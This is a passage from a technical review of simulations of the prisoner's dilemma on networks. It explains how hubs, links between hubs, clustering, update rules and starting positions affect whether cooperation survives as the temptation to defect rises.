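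At T = 5, the cooperating centre needs about seven updates to out-earn its rival, and it has roughly a 4 per cent chance of copying the rival before then. At T = 10, its defecting leaves earn as much as it does, so none of them copies it. The rival's payoff falls towards 10 as its own leaves switch to defection, but no lower, because the rival can always earn 10 by exploiting the cooperating centre. In about 8 per cent of cases, the cooperating centre copies the rival before the rival's last cooperating leaf has switched. Otherwise the two centres end up earning the same, and no strategies change after that. Above T = 10, the cooperating centre's defecting leaves out-earn it, and it eventually switches to defection.

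So the limit of 10 is the same as for a single star with ten cooperating leaves. The rival centre is more dangerous in the first few rounds, but it soon lowers its own payoff, while a defecting leaf next to a cooperating centre earns T in every round.

### Why it is harder to win a hub than to keep one

Unlike the leaves of a single star, the cooperating centre can convert its defecting rival, because its own leaves have no link to the rival. But the converted centre may return to defection. If all its leaves are already defecting when it converts, it earns only 1, from its link to the other centre. At T = 1.5, each of its leaves earns 1.5, so none of them copies it, and eventually it copies one of them.

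That centre then keeps switching, spending an average of about 66 rounds as a cooperator and 36 as a defector each time. The conversion lasts if the centre still has at least one cooperating leaf when it switches. With these numbers, that happens in roughly a quarter of cases.

A larger temptation makes it much harder for a cooperating centre to convert a rival centre. Suppose the cooperating centre has x cooperating leaves and its defecting rival has d. The rival copies it only if x > T(d + 1). After switching, the rival earns d + 1, and it is safe from its own defecting leaves only if d + 1 > T. Both conditions can hold only if x > T². Because each centre has at most 20 leaves, and leaves come in whole numbers, T must be below 4. At T = 5, the cooperating centre usually keeps its own star but can therefore never win the other one permanently.

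A converted hub gets more help in real networks, because its neighbours may have other cooperating neighbours to copy. In Szabó and Fáth's simulation of two linked hubs, random copying among the outer players keeps returning some cooperators to the defecting hub's neighbourhood, so the hub has partners if it switches to cooperation. They add that a small difference in the hubs' sizes does not change the result.

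Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested whether cooperation is also harder to regain than to keep across an entire population. They changed T in small steps in the weak game and let the population settle after each step. On random networks where everyone had the same degree, cooperation at a given T was the same whether T had been rising or falling. On Erdős–Rényi networks, cooperation at a given T was higher while T was rising than when T fell again after almost everyone had defected. The few remaining cooperators did not start to increase substantially in number until T had fallen to about 1.6.

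Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found a strong difference in only about 5 per cent of their 5,000 Barabási–Albert networks, but most populations had not come close enough to full cooperation or full defection for it to appear. When they forced a few cooperators and defectors to remain, they could push the populations closer to either extreme without losing a strategy, and all 100 networks they tested showed the difference. Where this difference appears, cooperation depends on the population's past as well as on the current temptation.

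### Two hubs with the same followers

A cooperating hub and a defecting hub can also coexist forever, as Floría and colleagues show in their dipole model. The two hubs are not linked to each other, but both are linked to every player in a shared group of n_F followers, who may also be linked among themselves. The cooperating hub is also linked to n_C further cooperators, called its tail, who have no links to the shared followers.

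The defecting hub never switches, for the same reason that the head of a crown never does. A cooperating follower with c cooperating neighbours among the other followers earns at most c + 1, including 1 from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub exploits the follower and all c of those neighbours, so it earns at least T(c + 1).

The cooperating hub survives because of its tail. If every follower defects, it still earns n_C + S·n_F. A defecting follower with at most k_F links to other followers can earn no more than T(k_F + 1). The cooperating hub is therefore safe if

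n_C > T(k_F + 1) − S·n_F.

Both hubs then keep their strategies forever, while the followers keep switching between cooperation and defection. With 4,000 followers, each linked to four other followers, S = 0 and T = 2, a tail of 11 cooperators is enough. At S = −0.1, the cooperating hub could lose up to 400 to its followers and would need a tail of more than 410.

A cooperator who keeps a hub may still have few followers. In the simplest case, the followers have no links to one another, S = 0 and the tail is tiny compared with the shared group. If a share c of the followers cooperate, the hubs earn c·n_F and T·c·n_F. A cooperating follower copies the defecting hub with probability c/2, and a defecting follower copies the cooperating hub with probability c/(2T). The two flows balance when

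c = 1/(T + 1).

The share of followers cooperating at any given time falls smoothly as the temptation to defect, T, rises, from 40 per cent at T = 1.5 to 17 per cent at T = 5 and 9 per cent at T = 10. Even at T = 10, a tail of 11 cooperators is enough to keep the cooperating hub safe.

The decline is not smooth when the followers are linked to one another. Floría and colleagues simulated 4,000 followers with four such links each, again with S = 0. When the tail was small compared with the group of followers, fluctuations in the number of cooperators peaked at a certain temptation, T*. They interpret this peak as a phase transition, a sudden change between two kinds of collective behaviour. A simpler calculation in which every follower had the average share of cooperating neighbours predicted no such change.

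The outcome depends on whether small clusters of cooperating followers survive. Above T*, cooperating followers are few and mostly isolated, so their defecting neighbours soon convert them. Below T*, clusters last long enough to gain members before one of the hubs converts them again. Floría and colleagues estimate when a cluster can resist its defecting neighbours. A follower with two cooperating neighbours and a link to the cooperating hub earns 3, while a typical defecting neighbour exploits that follower and the hub, earning 2T. The follower therefore resists if T is below 1.5.

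T* is therefore the critical temptation for cooperation among the followers, not for the hub. By the condition above, a cooperating hub with a tail of 100 cooperators and the same four links per follower is safe while T is below 20. Such a hub can keep cooperating long after most of its followers have stopped.

The dipole model has a different outcome from Szabó and Fáth's simulation for two reasons. Szabó and Fáth's hubs are neighbours, so the defecting hub can copy the cooperating one. Each hub also has its own outer players, so copying can raise one hub's payoff while lowering the other's. In the dipole model, every cooperating follower adds 1 to the cooperating hub's payoff and T to the defecting hub's.

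Adding a link between the two dipole hubs would therefore threaten the cooperating hub. Suppose T = 1.5, S = 0 and 40 of 100 shared followers cooperate, with no links among the followers. The defecting hub would earn 61.5, and the cooperating hub would earn 40 plus the size of its tail. To be safe at that moment, the cooperating hub would need a tail of at least 22, compared with 2 without the link. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) also finds that the outcome depends on the surrounding links. In some of its small example networks, a defecting hub can convert a cooperating hub it is linked to, and in another it cannot.

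## What happens to cooperation in simulations as the temptation rises?

The limits derived so far apply to individual hubs. A population has many hubs with different limits, and most of its players have only a few neighbours, so cooperation can start to decline long before the temptation reaches the largest hubs' limits. On Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 4, cooperation starts to fall steeply at about T = 1.7, yet some hubs still cooperate at T = 2.9. On Erdős–Rényi networks, the decline starts earlier, and cooperation has almost disappeared at T = 2. These figures come from simulations of the weak game with proportional imitation, and they change considerably when S is negative or players use a different imitation rule.

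### Temptations between 1 and 2

Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks dominates across the game's entire range. A year later, Santos and colleagues wrote that cooperators on these networks dominate for all values of T above 1. Both ranges end at T = 2, the conventional limit of the weak game, so neither result covers higher temptations.

Santos and colleagues found the same pattern with populations from 100 to 100,000 players, although chance affected the results more in the smallest ones. The pattern also held when players updated their strategies one at a time. Poncela and colleagues, however, found that larger networks with the same average degree had more cooperation, because their largest hubs had more neighbours.

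Poncela and colleagues also varied the network in small steps from Barabási–Albert to Erdős–Rényi, keeping 2,000 players and an average degree of 4. At a given T, cooperation fell smoothly as the players' degrees became more equal. Erdős–Rényi networks still had more cooperation than random regular networks, so even small differences in degree help cooperators.

Simulations give different results for how much cooperation remains on Barabási–Albert networks when the temptation T is near 2. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023), almost all players cooperate at T from 1.5 to 1.9 as long as links cost little. In *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008) found that cooperation declined steadily as T rose from 1, on networks with 5,000 players and an average degree of 6.

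Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Li and Yong (2015), in *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks*, plotted single runs at T = 1.5 on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players. The share of cooperators swung widely, and they report that cooperation sometimes took a very long time to spread or disappeared after spreading. They add that it rarely spreads when players have many links on average. A curve of average cooperation against T therefore summarizes many runs at one network density, and a single population may be far from it.

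### A negative sucker's payoff does more damage

Santos and colleagues mapped cooperation for T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1. The prisoner's dilemma occupies the quarter of this map where T is above 1 and S is below 0. The map also includes two milder games. In the snowdrift game, T is above 1 and S is above 0, so cooperating is the better reply to a defector. In the stag hunt, T is below 1 and S is below 0.

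In a well-mixed population, defectors took over the entire prisoner's dilemma quarter of the T-S plane, where T is the temptation to defect and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Cooperators survived in part of that quarter on networks whose degrees varied only slightly, and in a larger part on scale-free networks. On scale-free networks, raising T from 1 to 2 made little difference, but lowering S soon led to defection.

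The payoffs of a single hub give an idea of why the border is so flat. Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and each of its defecting neighbours has two cooperating neighbours. The hub earns 25 + 25S and each of those defectors earns 2T, so the hub is safe if

S > 0.08T − 1.

The hub can tolerate any S above −0.92 at T = 1 and any S above −0.84 at T = 2. Doubling the temptation hardly changes the limit because the defectors have few cooperators to exploit, whereas any reduction in S lowers the hub's payoff by 25 times as much. Players with few links stop cooperating at values of S much closer to zero, so the limit for the whole population is also closer to zero than the hub's.

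Santos and colleagues add a second reason. Random and scale-free networks have many links between distant parts of the population, which prevent cooperators from forming compact clusters. Cooperators therefore have more defecting neighbours, each of whom reduces their payoff when S is negative. In the simulations, large differences in degree outweigh this disadvantage but do not remove it.

The choice of game matters when comparing thresholds. In the weak game, S stays at 0 as T rises, so the game moves along the top edge of the prisoner's dilemma quarter. In the donation game, S = 1 − T, so the game moves diagonally towards the corner where T = 2 and S = −1. Li and Yong simulated a game with T = 1.8 and S = −0.8 on Barabási–Albert networks, using the Fermi rule. In the version of their model that reduces to the ordinary dilemma, defectors took over almost the whole network. A result such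 as "cooperation survives up to T = 2" can't be applied to the donation game unless the researchers simulated that game too.

### Permanent cooperators and switching players

The same average level of cooperation can come from a few players who always cooperate or from many who cooperate part of the time. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues distinguished these cases in the weak game, on networks with 4,000 players and an average degree of 4. Each player began as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. After letting the population settle for at least 5,000 generations, they followed every player for another 10,000 and counted as permanent only those who never changed strategy. They averaged every result over at least 1,000 runs.

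If permanent cooperators make up a share p of the population, and switching players make up a share s and spend a fraction f of their time cooperating, the average share of cooperators is

p + s·f.

Average cooperation can be much higher than the share of players who always cooperate. If 10 per cent of players always cooperate and the other 90 per cent switch strategies, cooperating half the time, then 55 per cent of the population cooperates on average.

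On Erdős–Rényi networks, permanent cooperators account for all the cooperation just above T = 1, and they outnumber those on Barabási–Albert networks. Their number then drops abruptly as T rises, and at some temptations almost everyone switches strategy. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tracked this decline by slowly raising T on Erdős–Rényi networks of 120,000 players. Up to T ≈ 1.16, one group of permanent cooperators covered nearly the entire network. At T ≈ 1.23, there were about 160 groups, and the largest contained only 15 per cent of the players. By T ≈ 1.8, only one very small group was left.

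On Barabási–Albert networks, the single group of permanent cooperators around the hubs loses its outermost members first as T rises. Defectors can reach only a small part of the group at a time because many of its members have no neighbours that switch strategies. On Erdős–Rényi networks, permanent cooperators are split into many groups, which leaves far more of them exposed. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, found that the single group can break up when the links are randomly rearranged, so it depends on the network's wiring as well as its degrees.

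In *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations* (2008), Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues extended the simulations on Barabási–Albert networks to higher temptations and sorted the players by degree.

| Temptation | Permanent cooperators | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.7 | At least 90 per cent of the population | A few switching players with low or intermediate degree |
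| 1.7 to 2 | Down to about 10 per cent | Switching players take over among those with up to 11 neighbours |
| 2 to 2.9 | Mostly players with higher and higher degrees | Switching players spread to better-connected nodes |
| Above 2.9 | At most the largest hubs | Permanent defectors replace switching players at all degrees |

The number of permanent cooperators thus falls most steeply between T = 1.7 and T = 2, within the range where the earlier papers describe cooperation as dominant. The two descriptions are compatible because players who switch strategies still cooperate much of the time. Between T = 2 and T = 2.9, the hubs keep cooperating while their neighbours cooperate less and less reliably, much as in the dipole model.

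In that range, most players above degree k* cooperate permanently, and most players below it switch strategies. The 2008 paper gives a rough argument for how k* changes with T. If cooperators are equally common around all players, payoffs are proportional to degree, and a cooperator with k neighbours is safe from a defector with k* neighbours if k > Tk*. Raising the temptation by a small ΔT endangers cooperators whose degrees lie between Tk* and (T + ΔT)k*. The boundary therefore rises by about k*ΔT, so it grows exponentially with T, as the simulations show.

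Assenza and colleagues found that players with an intermediate number of links, rather than those with the fewest, were the least likely to cooperate. Some players with very few links are connected only to hubs, so they copy the hubs' cooperation and have no other neighbours whose defection they could copy.

### What changes at T = 2

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues measured the chance that a network contains at least one group of permanent cooperators. On Erdős–Rényi networks, this chance began to fall at an intermediate temptation (T) and then dropped suddenly to zero at T = 2. On Barabási–Albert networks, it was still 1 beyond T = 2 and then declined gradually.

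The shape of the last groups of cooperators accounts for the sudden drop in cooperation. Poncela and colleagues observed that when permanent cooperators are very rare on Erdős–Rényi networks, they form closed loops. If a defector is linked to one member of a simple loop, the loop can resist it only when T is below 2, as with the triangle described earlier. Every exposed loop can therefore break up at the same temptation. A hub with dozens of cooperating neighbours can still resist a defector when T is above 2.

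An exposed cooperator with three or more cooperating neighbours can withstand a temptation above this limit. Such groups are more likely to occur somewhere in a very large network. When Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues raised T slowly in their population of 120,000, a tiny group of permanent cooperators usually survived to T = 2 or beyond.

The starting share of cooperators also affects whether cooperation survives at high temptation (T). On Erdős–Rényi networks at high T, Poncela and colleagues found that cooperation survived only if enough players cooperated at the start. On Barabási–Albert networks, some cooperation survived from any starting share, at every temptation where the two strategies could coexist. A higher starting share hardly changed the number of permanent cooperators on Erdős–Rényi networks, or on Barabási–Albert networks above T = 1.7. It mainly led to more players who kept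 switching strategies and fewer permanent defectors.

### A rule that reverses the ranking

*Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues, 2014) reports the opposite ranking. At temptations from about 1.6 to 2.0, its Barabási–Albert networks had much less cooperation than its random and small-world networks. The small-world networks were made by randomly rewiring 10 per cent of the links in a regular network. Each network had 1,024 players and 3,072 links, for an average degree of 6. Most simulations started with half of the players cooperating, and other starting shares made little difference at a temptation of 1.9.

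Each of their players compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in the group formed by itself and all its neighbours, rather than picking one neighbour for comparison. It then adopts the strategy with the higher average, so the update is deterministic. The averages use each player's total payoff over all its neighbours, without dividing it by the player's degree.

Zhang and colleagues also let players add up their payoffs over λ rounds before resetting everyone's total to zero. A player's total counts towards its current strategy, even if it earned part of that total with the other strategy. With λ = 1, cooperation was low. With a large λ and T = 1.9, it became fairly common on small-world and random networks but stayed close to zero on Barabási–Albert and regular networks.

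When Zhang and colleagues combined the same memory with proportional imitation instead of their own update rule, Barabási–Albert networks again had the most cooperation. They therefore attribute the reversed ranking to their update rule, not to memory.

Suppose that T = 1.9, that a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and that each neighbour has two cooperating neighbours, including the hub. The hub earns 25, each cooperating neighbour earns 2, and each defecting neighbour earns 3.8. Under proportional imitation, the hub would keep cooperating at this or any other T below 12.5.

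Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the hub averages its own payoff with those of its 25 cooperating neighbours. The average is (25 + 50)/26 ≈ 2.9, which is less than the defectors' 3.8, so the hub starts to defect even though it earned the most. With these numbers, it would keep cooperating only if T were below about 1.44. A hub's high payoff does much less to keep it cooperating under this rule because that payoff is averaged with those of many neighbours.

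The hub's neighbours belong to much smaller groups, where its payoff dominates the average, so in the same update the hub's 25 points lead all of them to cooperate. The hub now defects and scores 95 points against them in the next round, which makes defection the higher-scoring strategy in each of their groups. After the second update, all 50 neighbours defect as well. Zhang and colleagues found that Barabási–Albert populations tended strongly towards either full cooperation or full defection. At T = 1.9, more of them ended in defection, and cooperators were no longer more common on the hubs.

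The effect of regular lattices also depends on the update rule. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) reports that lattices significantly change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma when players copy their best-scoring neighbour, but not when players use proportional imitation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that large differences in degree are neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread cooperation. Their simulations support this without contradicting the earlier results for proportional imitation, and show that hubs help cooperators only if high-earning players tend to keep their strategies.

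### Which temptation is the threshold?

On Barabási–Albert networks under proportional imitation, cooperation declines over a wide range of temptations, so the threshold depends on how much cooperation is required. The threshold is a temptation of about 1.7 if at least 90 per cent of players must cooperate permanently, but about 2.8 on Assenza and colleagues' networks if an average of 5 per cent cooperators is enough.

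Cooperation collapses at a much clearer point on some networks. Assenza and colleagues also built scale-free networks with the same distribution of links per player but many triangles, meaning that two neighbours of the same player are often linked to each other. In the most clustered networks, nearly everyone cooperated up to T = 2, but cooperation dropped to almost nothing between T = 2 and T = 2.5. It fell to 5 per cent at T = 2.4, compared with T = 2.8 on the networks without clustering. The most clustered networks therefore had more cooperation than the unclustered ones at T = 2, but less at T = 2.6.

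Assenza and colleagues attribute the sharper fall to how defection spreads as the temptation rises. Without clustering, defection spreads gradually from players with fewer links to the hubs. In highly clustered networks, it affects players of all degrees at about the same temptation, so no group of well-connected cooperators remains to slow the decline.

The update rule can also determine whether cooperation ends gradually or suddenly. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of the field, cooperation can disappear continuously as T rises when chance affects whom players copy. Under deterministic rules, such as always copying the best-scoring neighbour, it disappears abruptly.

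Scale-free networks stop doing better than other networks at a different threshold. With Zhang and colleagues' rule and a long memory, this threshold is about T = 1.6, although cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks is still considerable at 1.5. Under proportional imitation, scale-free networks keep their advantage between 1 and 2, and the Erdős–Rényi networks are the ones that lose their last groups of permanent cooperators at T = 2.

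Most of these values also come from simulations in which the population starts afresh at each temptation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found a few Barabási–Albert networks where cooperation depended strongly on the population's history. After cooperation collapsed on these networks, it returned to 99.9 per cent only once the temptation T had fallen below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

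## How much depends on how hubs are linked and who holds them at the start?

Cooperation can differ greatly between two networks even if each player has the same number of neighbours in both. It also depends on whether hubs are linked to one another, how their followers are linked, and which strategy the hubs start with. Unless stated otherwise, the studies below use the weak game with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation.

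### Links between hubs

Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco attributed the high cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks to the direct links between hubs. They also found that cooperation could dominate when they limited how many neighbours a player could have. This is plausible under the rule T < x/y from the single-hub analysis, because a hub limited to 20 neighbours, 15 of them cooperators, is safe at T = 2 from a defector with seven or fewer cooperating neighbours.

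*Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, by Nath, Sinha and Roy, isolates the effect of how players are linked. They start from Barabási–Albert networks with 1,024 players and an average degree of 4, then repeatedly pick two links and exchange their ends, which changes who is linked to whom but not any player's degree. To get an index of how closely the hubs are linked, they multiply the degrees at the two ends of each link, add up the products, and divide by the largest total possible with those degrees. A link between two hubs with 50 neighbours each adds 2,500 to the total, while one between such a hub and a player with two neighbours adds only 100. An index near 1 means that hubs are linked to other hubs nearly as much as their degrees allow.

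Cooperation was highest when this index was between about 0.35 and 0.45. At T = 1.31, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs also peaked at an index of 0.4, and most hubs defected when the index was high. The lowest index that Nath and colleagues could produce was about 0.3, so they did not test networks whose hubs are completely isolated from one another.

*Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2009) uses a network much closer to that extreme. Each newcomer links to every member of a small active group and then joins it. One member then leaves the group and gains no more links, and well-connected members are less likely to leave. This produces a long chain whose degrees follow the same power law as a Barabási–Albert network. On average, the shortest path between two hubs with at least 50 neighbours passes through more than 100 other players, compared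 with just over one on the Barabási–Albert network.

Everyone cooperated on both networks up to about T = 1.4. Above that, cooperation fell much faster on the chain. At T = 2 and an average degree of 4, cooperation was half as common on the chain as on the Barabási–Albert network. At the same T but an average degree of 8, no one on the chain cooperated, while about 40 per cent of players on the Barabási–Albert network still did.

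Li and colleagues explain the difference with two stars of 50 links each, at T = 1.5, where one centre defects at the start and everyone else cooperates. If the centres are linked, the defecting one eventually copies the cooperating one, as in the earlier two-star contest. If the centres are connected only through a single intermediate player, that player earns 1 from the cooperating centre when it cooperates, while the defecting centre earns 1.5 by exploiting it. The defecting centre therefore never copies the intermediate player, even though proportional imitation keeps that player cooperating about 99 per cent of the time.

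This barrier depends on the intermediate player having few links. If it had two cooperating neighbours besides the defecting centre, it would earn 2, and the centre could copy it. In general, an intermediate player with more than T cooperating neighbours can convert a defecting hub whose other neighbours all defect.

### When a direct link hurts cooperators

Nath and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a small network in which a defecting hub is linked to a cooperating one. At T = 1.01, the cooperating hub copies the defecting hub with probability 0.207 if it picks that hub for comparison. That figure fits two hubs with five neighbours each, where the defector earns 5.05 and the cooperator earns 4. The cooperating hub would pick the defecting hub only one time in five, so its chance of switching in the first round would be about 4 per cent. The calculation also stops before the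 defecting hub's followers copy it and reduce its payoff. It proves that a direct link carries a risk, but not that defection will usually win.

Their simulations are stronger evidence, and the number of links between hubs helps to explain them. A defecting hub that has converted all its leaves still earns T from each cooperating hub it is linked to. Those hubs earn a lot themselves, so they are slow to copy it, and it keeps earning from them. If there are h of them, the defecting hub earns hT, and a cooperating hub needs more than hT cooperating neighbours to convert it. At T = 1.5, it needs at least two if h is 1, but 16 if h is 10.

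A direct link between hubs helps cooperators when the defecting hub depends mainly on followers who will copy it and the cooperating hub has followers of its own. It becomes dangerous when many hubs are linked, because a defecting hub can then get its payoff from the other hubs. Li and colleagues compare networks with almost no contact between hubs to networks with some, while most of the networks that Nath and colleagues rewired range from some contact to a great deal.

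*Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008) also found that limited contact works best. It divides players on a lattice into two types and adds temporary long-range links among the distinguished players. Cooperation survived at every temptation up to T = 2, and rare links were the most effective.

Yun, Masuda and Kahng (2010), in *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game*, varied the contact between hubs by adding shortcuts to a scale-free network of 10,924 players. The network starts as one link, which is replaced with a diamond of four links. Each of those four is then replaced in the same way, and so on. At every replacement, the two new players are linked to each other with probability p. Without these shortcuts (p = 0), few players cooperated permanently even at T = 1, and gradually fewer did as T rose. With all the shortcuts (p =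 1), almost everyone cooperated permanently up to a certain temptation, beyond which cooperation dropped suddenly. Hubs that had defected early on, along with most of their neighbours, eventually copied other hubs.

The experiment by Yun and colleagues cannot separate the effect of linking hubs from the effect of adding links among the newest players. They conclude that links between influential players raise cooperation, but adding all the shortcuts also raises the average degree from 3 to 4, and three quarters of the shortcuts join pairs of the newest players, who have the fewest links.

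### Degree correlation and clustering

A network is assortative if players tend to be linked to others with a similar number of neighbours, and disassortative if hubs are linked mainly to players with few neighbours. According to *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014), Rong and colleagues found that assortative scale-free networks favour defection because their hubs are closely connected. In disassortative networks, cooperators can avoid extinction on isolated hubs.

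*Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* reports that in Rong and colleagues' simulations, disassortative wiring increased cooperation at very large temptations but reduced it at moderate ones when copying was noisy. This fits the two-hub analysis. Isolating hubs from one another protects a cooperating hub from defecting hubs, which is most valuable when cooperation is about to disappear. But it also prevents the cooperating hub from converting them, which matters more when cooperators are strong enough to spread.

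*On the effect of memory on the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2022) reports the reverse. On its scale-free networks, assortative wiring reduced cooperation at small temptations and increased it at larger ones. Its players remember past rounds, and longer memories led to more cooperation, so its results are not directly comparable with those for players who respond only to the latest round. Still, the disagreement means degree correlation alone does not determine whether a network helps cooperators at high temptation.

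*Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013) also finds that degree correlation matters less than the survival of the largest hubs. Its networks kept changing during the game, and two of the rewiring schemes made them disassortative. Cooperation was fragile under one of these two schemes, so disassortative wiring did not guarantee that cooperation would survive.

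Clustering, or an abundance of triangles, has an effect of its own. Assenza and colleagues varied it without introducing degree correlation. In their networks, each newcomer makes its first link by preferential attachment. With a chosen probability, each further link goes to a neighbour of the player the newcomer has just joined, which closes a triangle. As described earlier, cooperation stayed high up to T = 2 on their most clustered networks. They note that this agrees with what Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco had found on other highly clustered scale-free networks.

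They suggest that triangles help because leaves around a hub can earn from one another and so need not copy the hub at once if it defects. This protection is weak under proportional imitation. Suppose T = 1.5 and a defecting hub with 50 neighbours has five cooperators left to exploit, so it earns 7.5. A cooperating leaf that compares itself with the hub copies it with probability 0.10 if the leaf earns nothing, and 0.087 if it earns 1 from another leaf. The triangles probably matter more while the hub cooperates, because a leaf linked to one other cooperating leaf then earns 2 instead of 1 and can better resist other defectors.

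Clustering does not always help cooperation. When Li and colleagues' chain is large, its clustering coefficient is about 0.83, higher than in any of Assenza and colleagues' networks, yet cooperation does worse than on the almost unclustered Barabási–Albert network. In Nath and colleagues' simulations, as the links between hubs increased, the neighbourhoods of cooperating hubs became steadily more clustered, but cooperation declined.

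### Who starts on the hubs

Most simulations assign the starting strategies at random. In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang compared random assignment with placing the initial defectors on either the best-connected or the least-connected players. They used Barabási–Albert networks of 3,000 players and the Fermi rule for copying.

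When defectors started on the hubs, cooperation survived well only if the temptation to defect, T, was small. If defectors held more than the top half of players by degree, cooperators died out at every T. The least-connected half of a Barabási–Albert network has few links within it, so cooperators placed there have hardly any cooperating neighbours to support them. When cooperators started on the hubs, a small number of them could produce high cooperation at almost any T up to 2, and the population settled faster than from a random start.

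Cooperators benefit from starting in well-connected positions only if the network has real hubs. Brask and Brask (2019), in *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, simulated networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 10, half of whom cooperated at the start. On Barabási–Albert networks, placing cooperators on the better-connected half raised cooperation at all temptations from T = 1 to T = 2. Merely making well-connected players more likely to start as cooperators worked almost as well. On Erdős–Rényi networks, neither arrangement made a noticeable difference, because the cooperators' extra links were too few to outweigh the defectors' higher payoff per cooperating neighbour.

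Brask and Brask then rewired both kinds of network to make them as assortative as possible, which produced clusters of players with similar degree, joined by narrow bridges. If every well-connected player started as a cooperator, defectors took over one cluster quickly but took a long time to cross the bridge to the next. On the rewired Erdős–Rényi networks, this kept average cooperation above about 20 per cent even at T = 2. Brask and Brask call defectors inside the cooperating clusters Trojan horses, and a few of them were enough to remove the benefit.

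That benefit may also be temporary. Brask and Brask stopped each run after 10,000 rounds, when defection was still spreading across one bridge after another, so the final figures partly measure how long the bridges delay defection rather than the level at which cooperation would settle.

Cooperators who start close together can do better than cooperators who start on hubs. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, placed the players on a disc, with hubs near the centre and players who tend to link to one another at similar angles. He made half of the players cooperators at the start, either scattered at random, mostly on hubs, or all within one section of the disc. He used the Fermi rule and counted a start as successful if at least about 30 per cent of players cooperated at the end. The table shows which start succeeded at payoffs where the others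 failed. A lower power-law exponent means more unequal degrees.

| Network | Exponent | Clustering | Successful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connections | 2.1 | 0.22 | Hubs |
| Artificial network | 2.4 | 0.5 | Hubs |
| Artificial network | 2.9 | 0.6 | One section |
| Scientific co-authors | 3.9 | 0.66 | One section |

Kleineberg also fixed the payoffs at T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which correspond to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, and varied the artificial networks. Placing cooperators at random always led to very little cooperation. Cooperators who started on hubs succeeded only if degrees were unequal enough. Cooperators who started in one section of the disc survived if the degree exponent was above about 2.5, the clustering was above about 0.5 and the group had more than about 1,000 members. Most of their links then stayed within the group, so few defectors could exploit them. Very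 large hubs have links all over the disc, which exposes the group to defectors from outside.

In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) studied how unequal degrees should be to favor cooperation when starting strategies are assigned at random. They grew networks of 1,000 players by linking each newcomer to two existing players, chosen with probability proportional to their age raised to the power α. At α = 0, all existing players are equally likely to be chosen, and no large hubs form. At α = 0.5, the degrees follow the same power law as in a Barabási–Albert network, and higher values produce even larger hubs. They used the Fermi rule and set S = 1 − T, as in the donation game.

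When payoffs had a fairly weak influence on copying (β = 0.3), α had to reach a minimum before cooperators could take over. They did so reliably over the widest range of temptations when α was between 0.6 and 0.9. Above 0.9, larger hubs allowed cooperation to win at higher temptations but made it less certain to win at lower ones. Over a wide range of temptations, a population could end in either full cooperation or full defection.

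In that range, the hubs' starting strategies were strongly correlated with the outcome, while those of players with low or medium degree predicted little. Pinheiro and Hartmann defined a hub as a player with more than two thirds of the largest degree in the network, and very few players met that threshold. An average of 50 per cent cooperation on such a network can mean that half of the populations cooperate fully because their hubs happened to start as cooperators. Even with cooperating hubs, though, cooperation was unlikely to last if too few other players cooperated at the start.

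### Cooperation around defecting hubs

Cooperation can also be common in a network where defectors hold some of the hubs. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, let the network grow while its members were playing. Newcomers start as cooperators or defectors with equal probability and prefer to link to players with high payoffs. Player i attracts a new link with probability proportional to

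1 − ε + ε·f_i,

where f_i is its accumulated payoff and ε is 0.99. A player who earns 50 is thus about 5,000 times as likely to attract a link as one who earns nothing. Ten newcomers arrive for every round of the game, until there are 4,000 players.

A defecting hub normally weakens as its neighbours copy it, but under this arrangement new cooperators keep arriving to replace those neighbours while the network grows. The hub's high payoff attracts these newcomers, so defectors can gain and hold the best-connected positions. Hubs still need some cooperation to form. *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment* points out that if everyone defected, all payoffs would be zero and newcomers would choose their neighbours at random.

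Poncela and colleagues then stopped growing the network and let the game continue. At T = 2.2, most players with few neighbours were cooperating after 10,000 rounds, but some hubs were still defecting after ten million. Hubs almost never defected for this long when T was low, but did so more often as T rose.

The defecting hubs lasted so long for two reasons. Cooperators and defectors with the same degree earned similar payoffs at the end of growth, so hubs had only a tiny chance of switching under proportional imitation. The defecting hubs were also linked mainly to players with few neighbours, not to cooperating hubs. As in the dipole model, these players kept switching strategies without converting the hubs. The cooperating hubs were linked to one another and to many other cooperators.

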